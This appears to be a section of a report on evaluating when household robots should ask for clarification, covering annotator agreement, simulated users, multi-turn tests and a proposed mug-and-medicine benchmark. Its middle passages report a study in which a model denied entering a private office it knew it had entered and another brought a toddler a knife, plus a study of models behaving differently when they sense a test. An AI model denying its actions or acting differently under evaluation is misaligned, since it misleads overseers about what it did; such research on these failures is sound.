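Unanimity makes labels more reliable, but it removes the cases in which the decision is hardest. Suppose a fraction $x$ of annotators would call an instruction ambiguous. Three annotators chosen at random agree with probability

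$$x^3 + (1-x)^3$$

An instruction that 95% of annotators would call ambiguous is kept 86% of the time. An instruction that splits annotators evenly, as "the large chair" might when one chair is only slightly larger than the next, is kept 25% of the time, and is then equally likely to be labeled ambiguous or unambiguous.

A model will probably score higher on the remaining items than it would in a home, where people don't filter their requests. The filtered test also can't show whether a robot asks more often as its evidence gets weaker, because most of the borderline items are gone. A dataset could keep these items and publish the votes so that researchers can report results for easy and disputed cases separately.

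A second problem is that a label combines how likely a mistake is with how serious it would be, and more annotators wouldn't solve this. For example, Ding and colleagues' definition depends on whether a guess would be hazardous, so the same sentence could deserve one label for a mug and another for medicine.

It would be cleaner to estimate the probability first and weigh the consequences later. One person has a target in mind and gives the instruction in a real scene. Twenty other people then see and hear what the robot would, and each picks an object. If 19 of them pick the target, the probability is roughly 0.95, which is enough for a mug but not for medicine. Twenty people are too few to establish a probability near the 0.998 threshold for medicine, so the test should count a medicine request as clear only if something identifies the bottle outright, such as its full name on a label that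 the robot can read.

Testing people is another way to check the labels. On AbstainEQA, people declined to answer 88.6% of the questions with an unclear object, but only 75.2% of those that depended on taste, such as whether a painting is beautiful. Two annotators had reviewed every item, so when people answered anyway, they may have overlooked the problem or disagreed with the label. In either case, a model shouldn't need to score 100% to match a person.

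Even the robot's reply can be hard to classify. Four people labelled 200 replies for Yeke and colleagues. They all agreed on 180 and settled the other 20 by discussion. The choice of AI judge matters too. Yeke and colleagues also considered Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its published precision implies that it mistook about 12 of the 147 actions for abstentions, four times as many as the judge they chose. With Claude as the judge, a robot that never asked could appear to ask 8% of the time.

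### Simulated users and real ones

Collecting people's answers to a robot's questions is slow and expensive, so many tests use a simulated user. In Wang and Rambow's benchmark, for example, GPT-5.4 is prompted to answer using only information in the target pictures and a person's description.

Wang and Rambow give two reasons to trust this arrangement. In an earlier study, human partners working with GPT-5.2 in the same role found about 85% of the targets in the first round. Replacing GPT-5.4 with another model gave comparable results. These checks suggest that people can understand a model's descriptions and that the findings don't depend on one model, but they don't show that real users would answer a robot's questions the way GPT-5.4 does. Taioli and colleagues compared real and simulated users and found the same success rate with both, but in only 40 episodes.

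The difference could determine whether asking is worthwhile. With perfect answers, the example robot loses 3,060 seconds, 540 fewer than a robot that never asks. If one answer in ten leads it to the wrong object, its 270 questions cause 27 more mistakes and the loss rises to 4,680 seconds, which is more than if it never asked. An error rate of one in ten is realistic, judging by the photograph test by Terashima and colleagues.

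A simulated user will answer any number of questions without losing patience, so the test has to penalize each question the robot asks. Researchers could make the simulated answers more realistic by recording how real people respond to the robot's questions, then having the simulated user give wrong answers, extra details and "I don't remember" at the same rates. A smaller test with real users would then show whether the simulation predicts the right results.

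### From one image to a whole errand

RoboAbstention gives the model one image and records one reply. Yeke and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out multi-turn conversations and changes in the scene. It also prevents a robot from looking around first or asking on the way to the kitchen, either of which can be better than asking immediately. Over a whole episode, a late question may be fine if the robot asks it before doing anything irreversible.

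Task success in an episode doesn't reliably show whether a robot asked at the right time, because the robot can ask the right question and then drop the mug, or guess correctly without asking. A test should therefore record when the robot asked, which object its gripper first closed on, and whether it completed the task. It should also record whether the robot corrected itself. Wang and Rambow count "self-repairs", in which a model changes an earlier choice after getting new information. A robot would do the equivalent if it put the white mug back after the user mentioned a chipped handle.

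The same robot can also behave differently from one run to the next. Yeke and colleagues ran each model ten times on 100 of the tasks, and the decision to act or abstain varied least for GPT-5.4 and most for Llama 4 Maverick. A test that runs each scene only once can't distinguish a robot that always asks about the same half of the scenes from one that has a 50% chance of asking about any scene.

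### Good answers in text, bad choices in a simulated room

The easiest test is to describe a situation in words and ask the model what it would do, but the results can be misleading. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, published by Anthropic in December 2026) tested the five latest generally available Claude models in six everyday scenarios, first as text and then with the models controlling a simulated robot. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in text, but in the simulation they often misunderstood their surroundings and behaved much less safely. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs, and Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had.

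Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so these figures don't estimate how often a robot would do such things in a home. The figures also don't measure whether a robot asks for clarification. The first concerns a dangerous object, and the second concerns an honest report. The study's summary doesn't describe any of the six scenarios as a test of a request that could refer to several objects.

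The reason for the gap still applies to such requests. A text version of the kitchen has to mention the four mugs, so the model doesn't have to notice them itself, which is where many models fail. In Ask-to-Act, for example, GPT-4o did far worse with camera images than with a full text description. A model that responds to the text version by saying it would ask which mug the user wants may detect only one mug through a camera. The denials in the office scenario are also a reason to take the record of events from the simulator or video rather than from the robot's own account.

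The wording of a test can change the result too. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in comparable real use. The tests were long tasks in which an agent came across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use, and the gap was largest for those that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test. Telling the agent that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true purpose or a false one shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions.

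Test results can therefore be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. If a prompt mentions that the robot should check for ambiguity, the test measures how well the robot follows that hint. The test should include a list of situations that call for abstention, like the one that greatly changed the results on RoboAbstention, only if the robot will also have that list in the home.

### A test for a household robot

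A test could use 200 scenes with mugs and 200 with medicine, each in four versions. The user says the same sentence in all four, such as "bring me the mug" or "bring me my tablets".

| Version | What is in the room | Mug | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Four that differ, with nothing to show which is meant | ask | ask |
| Single | One, with other objects in place of the rest | act | act |
| Strong hint | Four that differ, with evidence that makes one about 95% likely | act | ask |
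| Interchangeable | Four that are identical and equally suitable | act | act |

Most runs can be done in a simulator, as long as the robot works from camera images and has to carry out the errand. The designers should repeat a tenth of the scenes with a physical robot and real users, who each hold a card showing the target. The test should mix these requests with ordinary errands and use the same prompt that the robot will use in the home. The designers should keep the scenes private, since Yeke and colleagues warn that models may overfit to a public benchmark over time.

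For each version, the testers record how often the robot asks, how many questions it asks, and how often it brings the wrong object, whether or not it asked first. They then weight the versions by how common each is in real use and calculate the total harm and inconvenience from mistakes and questions, separately for mugs and medicine.

The testers run the same robot twice more, once with questions switched off and once with a question before every errand. To pass, the robot has to lose less time when it decides for itself whether to ask than it does in either of these runs. If it fails, it would serve its user better by always asking or never asking.

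Suppose one request in ten is open, the rest are clear, and users always answer correctly. For mugs, the example robot loses 3.06 seconds per request, compared with 3.60 if it never asks and 10 if it always asks, so it passes. With 200 open scenes and 600 clear ones, its advantage over never asking is 0.54 seconds, with a margin of error of roughly 0.3 seconds.

For medicine, picking the wrong box counts as a loss of 6,000 seconds. A robot that never asks loses 360 seconds per request, while one that always asks still loses 10. The example robot loses 38.7, nearly all of it from the one open request in ten on which it doesn't ask. It fails because it loses more than it would by always asking. With the same needless-question rate of 20%, it would have to ask about at least 98% of the open medicine requests to pass. The testers could be 95% confident that it meets this threshold if it asked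 about all 200, but not if it picked a box without asking even once.
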